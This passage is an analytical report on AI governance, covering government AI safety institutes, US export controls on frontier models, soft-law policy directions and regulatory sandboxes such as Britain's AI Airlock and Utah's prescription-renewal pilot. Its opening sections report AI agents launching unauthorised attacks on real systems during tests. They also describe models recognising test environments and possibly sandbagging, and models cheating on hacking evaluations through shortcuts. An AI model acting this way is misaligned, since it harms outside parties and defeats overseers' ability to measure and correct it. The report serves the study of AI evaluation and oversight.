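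Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour, but the activity had begun on 25 July and nobody had been watching the runs live. The institute has since started to build finer controls on network access, and live monitoring that can block an agent. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and they also check that the task can be solved in the intended way. The institute told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, contacted others affected, and arranged to work on an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

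The Zero Energy test shows some sign of the new caution, since the models had no internet access during it. But the setup error in that test shows that the institute still makes mistakes when preparing experiments. Testing dangerous abilities is itself hazardous, so a government that opens such an institute should budget for containment as well as for researchers.

The incident also gave the institute a new behaviour to measure. In September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra made similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

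### Why a test result can mislead

Each result applies to one version of a model with particular tools and a particular budget. The institute found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes how capable it appears and how fast AI seems to be progressing. GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better on Zero Energy with more time or different instructions.

Developers also release the same model in different forms. OpenAI offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security specialists, so the institute would learn little about that version's safeguards by testing the ordinary one. With open-weight models, users can change the model after the test. In October 2026 the institute examined protein models whose developers had removed dangerous biological data before training. The removal worked, but users might be able to undo its effect through extra training,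 known as fine-tuning.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. A model that knows this much could behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

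An agent may also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. The institute cannot yet say how far the agents in July believed they were in a fictional scenario. If they did believe it, the right remedy may be to make the boundary of the exercise clearer, but if they knew that the maintainer was a real person, the model has a more serious fault.

A model can score highly on a test without showing the skill it was meant to measure, by finding the answer through an unintended shortcut. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found such cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Staff therefore have to check successes by reading records of what the model did, which can run to thousands of steps, and the institute has built software to help them.

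The institute's access to models is also uncertain because it is voluntary. A developer can delay or restrict it, or stop cooperating if the findings become too embarrassing. So far the institute has published unflattering results about both Anthropic and OpenAI and does not appear to have lost access to their models. That is encouraging, but it is evidence mainly about firms that chose to cooperate. Outsiders cannot easily find out which models the institute asked to see and did not get.

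### How other countries have designed their institutes

The United States announced its institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency that writes technical standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made it the AI industry's main contact in the federal government, and told it to assess both American and foreign models. The center relies largely on voluntary agreements for access to models, though federal policy also affects how early it sees new ones.

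The American and British institutes continued to work together after both were renamed. They had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

On 8 June 2026, Germany decided to create an institute, leaving much of the design for later. It began as a "virtual" institution with no organisation of its own (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). Staff at the Federal Office for Information Security cover security, and staff at the Federal Network Agency cover safety. The founding decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity. Ministers have since promised a second phase with a wider remit, covering the opportunities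 of AI as well as its risks. Outside proposals would add biological and chemical weapons and loss of control over AI.

The two agencies that house the German institute are regulators, though the institute itself will not regulate anyone. Interest groups have argued that it should be clearly separate from the agencies so that developers will trust it with their models. A company might well hesitate to show an unreleased model to colleagues of officials who could later penalise the company. But using existing agencies let Germany begin work within about two months, and a new body with its own statute could hardly have started that quickly.

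Pralle and colleagues identify a limited company owned by the federal government as one possible permanent form for the institute. Much of the appeal is flexibility and pay, since the institute competes for staff with the companies whose models it tests, and they offer far more than ordinary public-service salaries. The institute's location is also undecided. Both founding agencies have their headquarters in Bonn, while most federal ministers work in Berlin, and the choice matters because the institute has to recruit specialists and brief ministers at short notice.

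Canada put more weight on research. In November 2024 it launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years. The money pays for projects that academic researchers propose and for work that the government directs through its National Research Council. Britain's budget increase of October 2026 alone was several times Canada's five-year total. Canada can contribute to the science of testing on this budget, but it could not build a new Zero Energy every few months.

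### The international network and duplicated work

Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Canada and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. By February 2026 it had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods and run joint exercises, such as a 2025 test of AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on shared good practice. Germany's joint statements with Britain and France suggest that its institute will take part.

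Even with the network, several countries may pay for the same test. Building a good cyber range takes months, few people know how to do it, and a developer may allow only a few days for testing before release. If five institutes want those days, the developer will probably choose among them or give each one less time.

Some duplication is useful, though, because two teams that build their tests separately are less likely to make the same mistake. The setup errors in the July exercise and the Zero Energy test show that mistakes are common enough to matter. Countries could reasonably share software and routine tests, and repeat only the tests whose results a government is about to act on. They will still need to keep tests that contain secrets to themselves, and they will need their own tests for local languages and conditions, which a British or American team is unlikely to write.

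### Harm to minorities, and what institutes do not certify

When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, objected to the removal of bias from its scope. The change is visible on the institute's blog, where none of the titles or one-line summaries of nearly a hundred posts published between February 2024 and late October 2026 mentions bias or discrimination. The institute still studies some social harms, including manipulation of voters and AI-generated images of child abuse.

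Harm to a small group is easy to miss, even for testers who are looking for it. A hiring tool might wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants from a minority and 10% of all other qualified applicants. If the minority makes up 5% of qualified applicants, the tool wrongly rejects 11% overall, only one point more than if it rejected 10% of both groups. To find the difference, testers would have to know which group to measure separately and have enough cases from it. They would also need to test the hiring tool itself, because institutes mostly test the underlying models and the employer's data and settings may cause the problem.

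In the Ada Lovelace Institute's study *Under the radar?* (2024), Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew conclude that evaluations are useful for exploring what a model can do but cannot by themselves show that it is safe in real conditions. They add that developers can game some tests, for example by training a model on the questions, and they call for more testing in the settings where people use AI.

The institutes largely agree that evaluations have limits. The UK government wrote in 2023 that they might not reveal the full extent of a model's abilities or confirm that its safeguards work, and the British institute has never offered to certify a model as safe, which answers the criticism that it promises too much. But these caveats do not help a hospital or an employer decide whether to buy a particular product, and a developer can still advertise that a government institute tested its model. Institutes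 could reduce the confusion by stating next to each result which version they tested, what they did not test, and what change to the model would make the result out of date.

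## How far can policy directions steer AI without a new law?

An AI safety institute can report that a model is dangerous, but outside the EU none of the institutes that Schwab and colleagues examined can order a developer to change it. A government that wants someone to act on such a finding without waiting for parliament can issue a policy direction. Its effect depends mostly on the power the government already has over the people it addresses. A direction is only advice unless it is backed by a power such as a supervisor's to withdraw a bank's licence or a ministry's to refuse to buy a product.

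National strategies and statements of principle are not binding, while executive orders and ministerial directions bind officials. Firms also have to follow some other directions in practice, although no statute requires them to. These are mainly letters from financial supervisors to the firms they license and conditions that government departments set for their suppliers.

### Principles and voluntary frameworks

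Britain's five cross-sector AI principles are not legally binding, even on the regulators ministers addressed them to. A principle affects a firm only if a regulator turns it into guidance or changes what its inspectors look for. If a firm ignores the guidance, the regulator has to find a breach of existing law, because breaching a principle is not an offence. This can work well when a lender's algorithm treats customers unfairly, since the Financial Conduct Authority already enforces rules on how lenders treat customers.

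Policy directions to existing regulators work badly for developers of general-purpose models, who usually have no such regulator. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding British provisions that bear on general-purpose AI, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None imposes a duty on the company that provides the model. Much of the British effort falls on the state, with ten provisions that commit public authorities to assess AI risks themselves. When ministers published their AI principles, they expected to introduce a legal duty after a trial period, requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles. By July 2026 Britain still had no general AI statute.

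Singapore's voluntary frameworks contain far more technical detail. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, its AI Verify testing framework and a 2026 "starter kit" for testing applications explain how to attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also cover prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. A company might follow this advice because the methods are useful or because its customers ask for them, but it faces no penalty if it doesn't. The generative AI framework also recommends that companies report incidents above a severity threshold. The government has not set that threshold, so even a willing company can't tell which incidents to report. The only firm commitment that Schwab and colleagues found in this material is the government's own promise, in its 2023 national strategy, to test frontier models.

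### Buyers and supervisors

Japan's government has more influence over AI companies when it buys AI than when it gives general advice. The AI Promotion Act contains no fines, so under it the government can threaten little more than a company's reputation. Under the government's 2026 guideline on buying and using generative AI, a supplier's contract depends on meeting set conditions. Officials use check sheets to test whether the supplier's system meets them, and verify the system before release and again after a major update to the model. These conditions don't bind companies that never sell to the state.

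Financial supervisors have even more leverage, because a bank cannot operate without a licence. In a 2026 guidance note, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) tells the institutions it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Supervisors elsewhere have used other existing responsibilities. Israel's guidance is based on money-laundering law, and Britain's on operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep services running through a disruption. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the legal basis matters less than the existing relationship between firm and supervisor. The firms are already registered with the supervisor and answer to it, so a firm that ignores the guidance can expect questions at the next contact.

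The same relationship limits what supervisors can do. They can make a bank check its AI supplier, but the supplier has no obligations to them unless they also license it. Incident-reporting duties also tend to keep the triggers of older rules, so a bank may not have to report even a serious model failure if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. Across the sector-specific instruments in the sample, in finance and elsewhere, only four provisions call for evaluation of the general-purpose model itself, and none of them is enforceable.

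### Wording, legal form and behaviour

Schwab and colleagues coded the wording of each provision separately from the legal status of the document that contains it. Their sample has 382 provisions that request, require, forbid or permit something.

| Wording | Provisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation from a body without enforcement powers | 126 | 33% |
| Recommendation from a body with enforcement powers | 55 | 14% |
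| Requirement, such as "must" | 94 | 25% |
| Prohibition, such as "shall not" | 64 | 17% |
| Standing mandate for an institution | 27 | 7% |
| Duty to report | 9 | 2% |
| Permission | 7 | 2% |

Nearly half of the provisions are therefore recommendations. Schwab and colleagues call the 55 in the second row enforceable soft law, because they are only recommendations but their issuer could act against a firm that disregards them. Fifteen of them come from four financial-sector documents, issued in the UAE, South Korea, Britain and Israel. None come from India's financial guidance, because an advisory committee wrote it and the supervisor has not adopted it as an instruction.

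The figure of 55 may overstate how many recommendations can be enforced. In a second classification, Schwab and colleagues count only 32 with an enforcement route, all of them benchmarks that require a firm to comply or explain why it has not. Another 56 are promises that governments make about their own conduct. The remainder, just over half of all recommendations, rely only on the issuer's authority to publish them.

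Firm wording does not make a requirement legally binding either. Most of the 94 requirements appear in documents that are not binding law. In Japan, Schwab and colleagues found 25 provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in hard law, yet the procurement guideline is worded like a set of orders. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of government guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers for national security, which did not name the supplier the government had in mind, although everyone understood which one it was.

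Experts described similar cases in two other countries where non-binding guidance affects what firms do. Chile's consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. Labelling a chatbot costs very little, which may have helped, so this is weak evidence that firms would follow a recommendation that was expensive to carry out. In the UAE, the central bank's guidance note is not legally binding, but an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence.

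These accounts come from a few experts, and nobody has measured how many firms comply. Still, they are a reason not to rank countries by their number of binding laws. Strict laws can also be weak in practice. Schwab and colleagues found 39 absolute prohibitions, typically in criminal statutes and ethics charters, and 27 of them include no way of detecting a breach. A Japanese supplier that needs next year's contract may well be more careful than a company subject to a criminal ban that nobody monitors.

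### The United States in 2026

In the United States, a voluntary direction and an older law together gave the government great influence over the release of new models within weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which mostly instructs officials. For example, it gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days to issue binding cyber-defence directives to civilian agencies.

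The part of the order that covers AI developers is voluntary. According to the Federal Register's text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to design a framework under which a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models.

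Observers disagreed about what the order meant. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, treated it as a timid step by an administration that disliked regulation. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation argued when Trump signed the order that it in effect made approval compulsory, and by late June considered this prediction correct (*What Should Be Done*, 2026).

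On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic shut the models off for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

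The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. It described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

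The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly sent such letters about exports of computer chips to China, but never one this broad. It is not obvious how a worry about hacking falls under a power over weapons of mass destruction, and outsiders can't check without seeing the letter.

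OpenAI, the next developer to release a major model, was more cautious. On 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. The government then lifted the controls on Anthropic, as MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported, and both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after their withdrawal. A week later the administration reportedly cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly.

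Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework leaves out open models. It therefore doesn't address powerful Chinese models that anyone can download, while American companies that cooperate accept delays.

### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government is in effect licensing AI models. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, he writes that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI may have agreed freely to delay GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner (2026) returned to the argument in *The Many Open Questions*, an October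 article for the legal publication Lawfare, while the framework was still unpublished.

Conner's argument is persuasive about the effect on developers, because a request from an agency that has just taken a competitor's best products off the market is hard to refuse. But the public record contains only one forced withdrawal and one requested delay, and nobody has yet openly refused to take part. The Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion from a different political position, which helps Conner's case.

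Conner is less convincing when he calls the events a stark contradiction of the June order. The order's disclaimer says only that its own section does not authorise licensing, so it does not limit what the Commerce Department may do under other laws. An earlier article in Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly block any permit system without plausible statutory backing. That risk may explain why the administration relied on an existing statute. As with the UAE's central bank, a voluntary text gained force from a power the government already had.

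A normal licensing system would also include published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. The American arrangement has none of these in public, so developers bear much of the burden of licensing without its usual protections.

### The price of speed

Policy directions are attractive because legislation is slow. Brazil's general AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years. In the United States, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in 2024 to require risk reviews of AI in areas such as employment and housing, and reintroduced it in December 2025. Liu (2026) points out in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that the bill has never reached a floor vote. By contrast, Anthropic disabled its models the same day the Commerce Department acted.

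Officials can also reverse a direction quickly, which is useful when it was a mistake but makes good directions easy for their successors to undo. President Biden's main AI order lasted less than fifteen months, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind his export rule for AI. A company deciding whether to hire a large testing team has reason to wait if the rule may be gone in a year.

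Some secrecy is justified, since publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers, but that is no reason to keep the procedure secret too. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the government acted against Anthropic for safety or out of hostility. Just Security noted that suspicion of hostility arose immediately because the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a competitor of a company in which his family has invested. It offers these as possibilities, without evidence that either has happened.

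Secrecy affects other governments too. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to the American models that matter most to it, even if the developers are willing to share them.

The most serious weakness of policy directions is the lack of remedies. The June order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A business that built its service on Fable 5 lost access overnight, and nothing in the order entitled it to notice, reasons or compensation. The problem exists in milder forms elsewhere. A Japanese supplier that follows an informal hint may have no official decision to challenge. A bank customer harmed by an AI system depends on the supervisor to act, because supervisory guidance does not by itself give the customer a claim. A Chilean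 expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues thought that sector regulators keep up with technology better than legislatures do, but accepted that relying on them is less democratic.

Conner would keep the power to stop a model, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant the power for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. The government would keep most of its speed, because a court can review an emergency order after it takes effect.

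### Turning soft law into hard law

Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that governments begin with voluntary rules and plan from the start how to make them binding. Two American cases from the 2010s, one a success and one a failure, support the argument.

In 2013, an executive order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary cybersecurity framework, which it published in 2014. Two years later, officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework, so agencies were already using its terms when a 2017 order made it compulsory for them. They had 90 days to report on their progress, and those that did badly risked their technology budgets. The framework then spread to contractors. Ohio, Utah and several other states have given organisations a legal defence against data breach lawsuits if their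 security follows a recognised standard, such as this framework. The framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure as a whole.

In 2012 the Obama administration published the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary data-privacy principles that it intended to turn into law. That effort failed. When the administration released a draft bill in 2015, industry complained that it would obstruct innovation, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored the bill.

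Both efforts were decided about three years after publication, so timing does not explain why their outcomes differed. Liu argues that the government controlled the budgets of the agencies it wanted to bind, but had no such control over Facebook or Google and needed Congress. Liu expects AI to follow the same path as cybersecurity because the government is an important customer for AI companies. This seems right for the systems that agencies buy. It is less clear that government purchasing could control what a developer offers to everyone else, and the cybersecurity framework never became compulsory for the wider private sector.

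Liu does not set a timetable, but a government could. A legislature might pass a short law making certain voluntary rules binding after three years unless it votes to stop them. Supporters would then need a majority at the start, when the rules may seem less threatening, rather than at the end, when the privacy bill failed. Companies would also know the date in advance. But a fixed date is a drawback when AI capabilities change quickly. One model could not solve the British institute's hardest hacking test, but a later model released the same year did. A test method written into guidance in 2026 could be useless by the time it became law in 2029.

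The parts to convert into law are those that go out of date slowly, such as duties to report serious incidents, give reasons for restricting a model and allow an appeal. Test methods and capability thresholds could stay in guidance, which officials can change in weeks.

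## How do AI regulatory sandboxes work, and what have they shown?

In a regulatory sandbox, firms try their products under official supervision. Governments set up sandboxes partly to learn which rules suit AI products, and which obstruct them for no good reason, before turning guidance into binding law. So far regulators have learned a fair amount about where their rules fit AI badly, and one careful study found that a sandbox helped financial firms raise money. There is much less evidence on whether sandboxes make products safer for the public.

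### Advice, protection from fines, and waivers

Governments use the word "sandbox" for programs that give firms very different degrees of legal relief. In Britain's AI Airlock, the medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), advises developers of medical AI and helps them plan and run tests, but device law still applies to them. The EU's AI Act protects firms from fines if they follow the regulator's guidance. Utah goes furthest, because its officials can agree not to enforce a state rule, which lets a company do something that would ordinarily be illegal.

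| What the firm gets | Example | What the firm still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Advice under existing law | AI Airlock | All the usual duties and penalties |
| Protection from fines | EU AI Act | Lawsuits from people it harms, and suspension of the trial |
| Rules that officials agree not to enforce | Utah | Lawsuits from people it harms, and every law the agreement does not name |

A trial under existing law is the safest of these for the public, but it can't show what would happen if a rule were lifted. Utah normally requires a licensed professional to authorise a prescription renewal, so under existing law no company could have tested how well an AI system does this alone, however much advice it received.

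### From application to exit

Regulators first select who takes part. The MHRA took applications for its AI Airlock pilot for two weeks in autumn 2024 and received about 40, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). Applicants needed an innovative AI product that was meant to be a medical device, could benefit patients and raised a regulatory question. They also had to be ready to start testing. Two staff members read each application separately, and the team discussed any the two disagreed on. The team interviewed nine applicants and chose five. One became insolvent, so four finished.

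In Utah, a company writes to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to explain which state rule stands in its way. If the product is medical, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, outside clinicians review the proposal, a working group of the state medical board comments on it, and most applicants go through several rounds of revision. The office cannot approve a trial unless the agency that regulates the industry, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, also signs.

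The firm and the regulator then write a testing plan. Each Airlock firm worked with a case manager to set out its hypotheses, methods and timetable. A Utah plan typically also contains numerical targets that the company must meet before it gets more freedom. The company may propose these targets, but the office and the regulating agency must approve them. The state publishes the agreement.

The safeguards depend on how a trial could affect people. When Airlock firms tested products in hospitals, the AI ran alongside doctors on anonymised patient data, and nobody used its outputs to make decisions about patients. Utah's pilots, which do affect treatment, rely on lists of permitted drugs, a ban on controlled substances, and "hard stops" that send difficult cases to a human doctor.

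The regulator has to monitor the trial while it runs. The Airlock teams met at least weekly. In Utah, participating companies file monthly reports, and state law requires the office to audit them.

A trial also needs conditions for stopping. In Utah's newest medical pilots, the company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and the system immediately returns to full review by doctors. A company that misses a target cannot move to the next stage. The office can end any agreement at any time, for any reason.

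At the end of the trial, the firm reports what happened. Utah gives a company 30 days to submit a written report that includes any harm to users, lawsuits and complaints. The rule that officials had set aside then applies again, even if the trial went well. If the state wants the product to continue after any extensions run out, the legislature or the responsible agency has to change the rule.

### The EU's rules

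Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a member state may set up its required sandbox jointly with other countries. The authority running the sandbox helps participants identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether their remedies work. If it finds a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce, it can suspend or end the trial.

A participant that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaching the AI Act during the trial, but it remains liable for damage to other people. For example, if a company testing a hiring tool does everything the authority asks and the tool still unfairly rejects older applicants, the authority can't fine the company under the Act, but the applicants can sue under ordinary liability law.

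If the tool also breaches data-protection law, the company is safe from a data-protection fine only if the data-protection authority actively helped supervise the trial and gave guidance on compliance. A firm with a complicated product therefore has good reason to want several regulators involved, which makes the sandbox slower and more expensive to run.

The authority writes an exit report on the trial's activities, results and lessons. The firm can use it as evidence of compliance, and the bodies that check high-risk products must take it positively into account. The report can speed up their assessment but doesn't replace it. It becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. A firm whose trial went badly has a reason to refuse, so other firms may repeat its mistakes. Authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, which reduces this problem slightly.

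Under Article 58, authorities must decide on an application within three months, and small firms generally take part free of charge. Article 59 lets participants who are developing a system of substantial public interest, in a field such as health or transport, reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be good enough. They must keep the personal data in an isolated environment, must not use it in ways that lead to decisions about the people concerned, and must delete it afterwards.

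Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The firm needs an approved plan and normally the informed consent of the people involved, who can withdraw at any time. The test can last six months and be extended once by another six. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A tool that ranks job applications can meet this requirement, since an employer can rank them again, but the requirement would rule out many tests in which the first mistake does lasting damage.

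The July 2026 amendment gave countries an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to open their sandboxes, which suggests that most were not ready. The new date could leave firms little time to use a sandbox before the Act's postponed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to decide on applications, a firm that applies immediately would have about a month to learn from the sandbox before the duties begin.

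Spain started much earlier. Its government created a sandbox by decree in November 2023 and chose 12 high-risk AI systems for it in April 2025. The Act's high-risk duties were not yet in force, so the sandbox had no fines to protect participants from, and in practice it gave them advice. The Spanish authorities later published compliance guides that drew on the trial. Twelve systems is a respectable start for one country, but the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, from education to border control, so the trial could cover fewer than two systems per area on average.

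### Evidence from financial technology

The strongest evidence that sandboxes help firms comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 and admitted companies in successive groups. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) used this staggered entry to estimate the effect of admission. Companies raised about 15% more capital after entering, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50% in relative terms (for example, from 20% to 30%).

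Simply comparing participants with other firms would have been misleading because the regulator chose promising companies, which attract money anyway. Staggered entry helps because it allows a comparison between firms already in the sandbox and similar firms that will enter later. It doesn't completely solve the problem, because a company may apply just when its business starts to do well, and would then have raised more money even without the sandbox.

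The sandbox may have produced this result by settling real doubts about whether a product was legal, which is useful to customers as well as to the firm. Or investors may have treated admission as a sign of official approval, which gives participants an advantage over equally good firms that the regulator had no room for. Utah limits this second effect by forbidding participants to mention their agreement in advertising without permission.

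The study measures firms' finances and survival, not whether their customers were safer, and a company can raise more money while selling a harmful product. The result also may not apply to the largest AI developers, which have far less trouble raising capital than small financial start-ups.

### Britain's medical AI Airlock

The AI Airlock looks for problems in medical device law, and its four pilot projects found several. Philips used a language model to generate 4,000 artificial radiology reports, to see how developers could judge the quality of such data. A language model also did some of the checking, and it might make the same errors as the first model and so approve them. The agency had no rules on whether or how developers could use artificial data as evidence that a device complies with the law.

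AutoMedica tested a system that bases its answers on official clinical guidelines. It produced no invented statements in answer to 436 medical questions, while a model that did not use the guidelines produced 23. The test could still miss rare errors, because a system that invents something in 0.7% of its answers would have about a 5% chance of inventing nothing in 436 answers. The third firm, OncoFlow, tried different ways of explaining the outputs of a cancer-care system. Experts at its workshop liked several of them but wanted clearer direction from the regulator on what to document and for whom.

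Newton's Tree monitored an AI product as it handled 180 reports at two hospitals, and found that staff at one hospital relied on the AI too much. Tiredness, distraction, time pressure and differences in experience all contributed. Ordinary incident reporting might have missed this, because it usually begins after someone notices a mistake.

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The agency chose seven of 51 applicants, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), and grouped them around three questions:

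- When does an AI product do more than its stated purpose, so that different rules should apply?
- How should developers measure the accuracy of AI that analyses laboratory samples?
- How can developers update a product safely without seeking a new approval each time, and what should they monitor after it goes on sale?

The most informative project involved TORTUS, a system that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Its developer tested a guardrail meant to stop people from manipulating the system into exceeding its purpose. The guardrail worked well in a virtual environment but made no significant difference in real use, because doctors weren't trying to manipulate the system. It could still exceed its purpose without being manipulated. About 39% of real notes contained out-of-scope material when no guardrails were active and 20% when they were, so some of the guardrails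 evidently helped.

This shows what a sandbox can add to laboratory testing, and that a disclaimer is weak protection. A firm can write that its product only takes notes, but the product may start to suggest diagnoses anyway. In a workshop on Numan's weight-loss assistant, experts found a related problem. Features that each seemed low-risk, such as a long memory and personal advice based on test results, together made the product look like a medical device.

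The programme also found that human oversight can weaken over time. Doctors who see a system get nearly everything right may check it less carefully, so its rare errors are more likely to get through. Participants suggested monitoring how long reviewers spend on each review and how many changes they make. Regulators may therefore not be able to treat a doctor's review as a permanent safeguard.

The MHRA recommended new guidance on planned updates, intended purpose, and measuring the performance of AI-based laboratory tests. It also called for a wider approach to products that fall outside device law but are still used in healthcare. Woodnewton, an independent research agency, evaluated the second phase and found strong satisfaction with the method and with the chance to talk openly to regulators. The most consistent request was for the MHRA to turn its findings into clearer guidance. The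 Department of Health and Social Care has since funded a three-year third phase.

Participants' satisfaction with the Airlock does not show that it made patients safer, and the programme was not designed to measure patients' health. Four of the seven products in the second phase took part only through simulation, which in this programme means expert workshops. These workshops are useful for finding unclear wording in a rule but reveal little about how a product behaves.

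### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has taken a bigger risk by allowing rules to be waived temporarily for AI trials, which can show things that workshops cannot. Its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to grant these waivers. Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, proposed to renew routine prescriptions. It argued that doctors often renew long-term medicines without seeing the patient, that delays lead people to stop taking them, and that nearly every county in Utah is short of primary care doctors.

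Doctronic supported its proposal with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders were among the study's authors, and urgent care is a different task from deciding whether to keep a patient on a blood-pressure drug for another three months.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed an agreement in October 2025. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), for 12 months the state would not enforce its licensing rules when Doctronic's AI authorised a prescription renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI could not start or change a treatment, or prescribe controlled substances. It could renew only drugs on an approved list, which began with 191, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.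 Doctronic had to tell patients that they were dealing with AI, how it would use their data, and where to complain.

Patients kept their right to sue, but the state promised not to discipline a doctor simply for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. This is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI is responsible for mistakes in the way a doctor would be. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI.

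The plan had three phases. In the first, a doctor would approve every prescription renewal before it went to a pharmacy. In the second, the AI would send the renewal and a doctor would review the decision soon afterwards. In the third, doctors would check only a random sample. The first phase was to cover 250 patients and the second another 1,000, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company.

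The state later changed the test for leaving phase one. Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before that group can advance, and the office must still approve the move. This is a clear improvement because under the old rule the AI could have qualified to renew antidepressants largely by handling blood-pressure pills. The office also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

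Even 250 prescriptions per group is too few to rule out rare harm. If one renewal in 83 caused a serious injury, the state would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 250. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 renewals without a serious injury.

#### The early results

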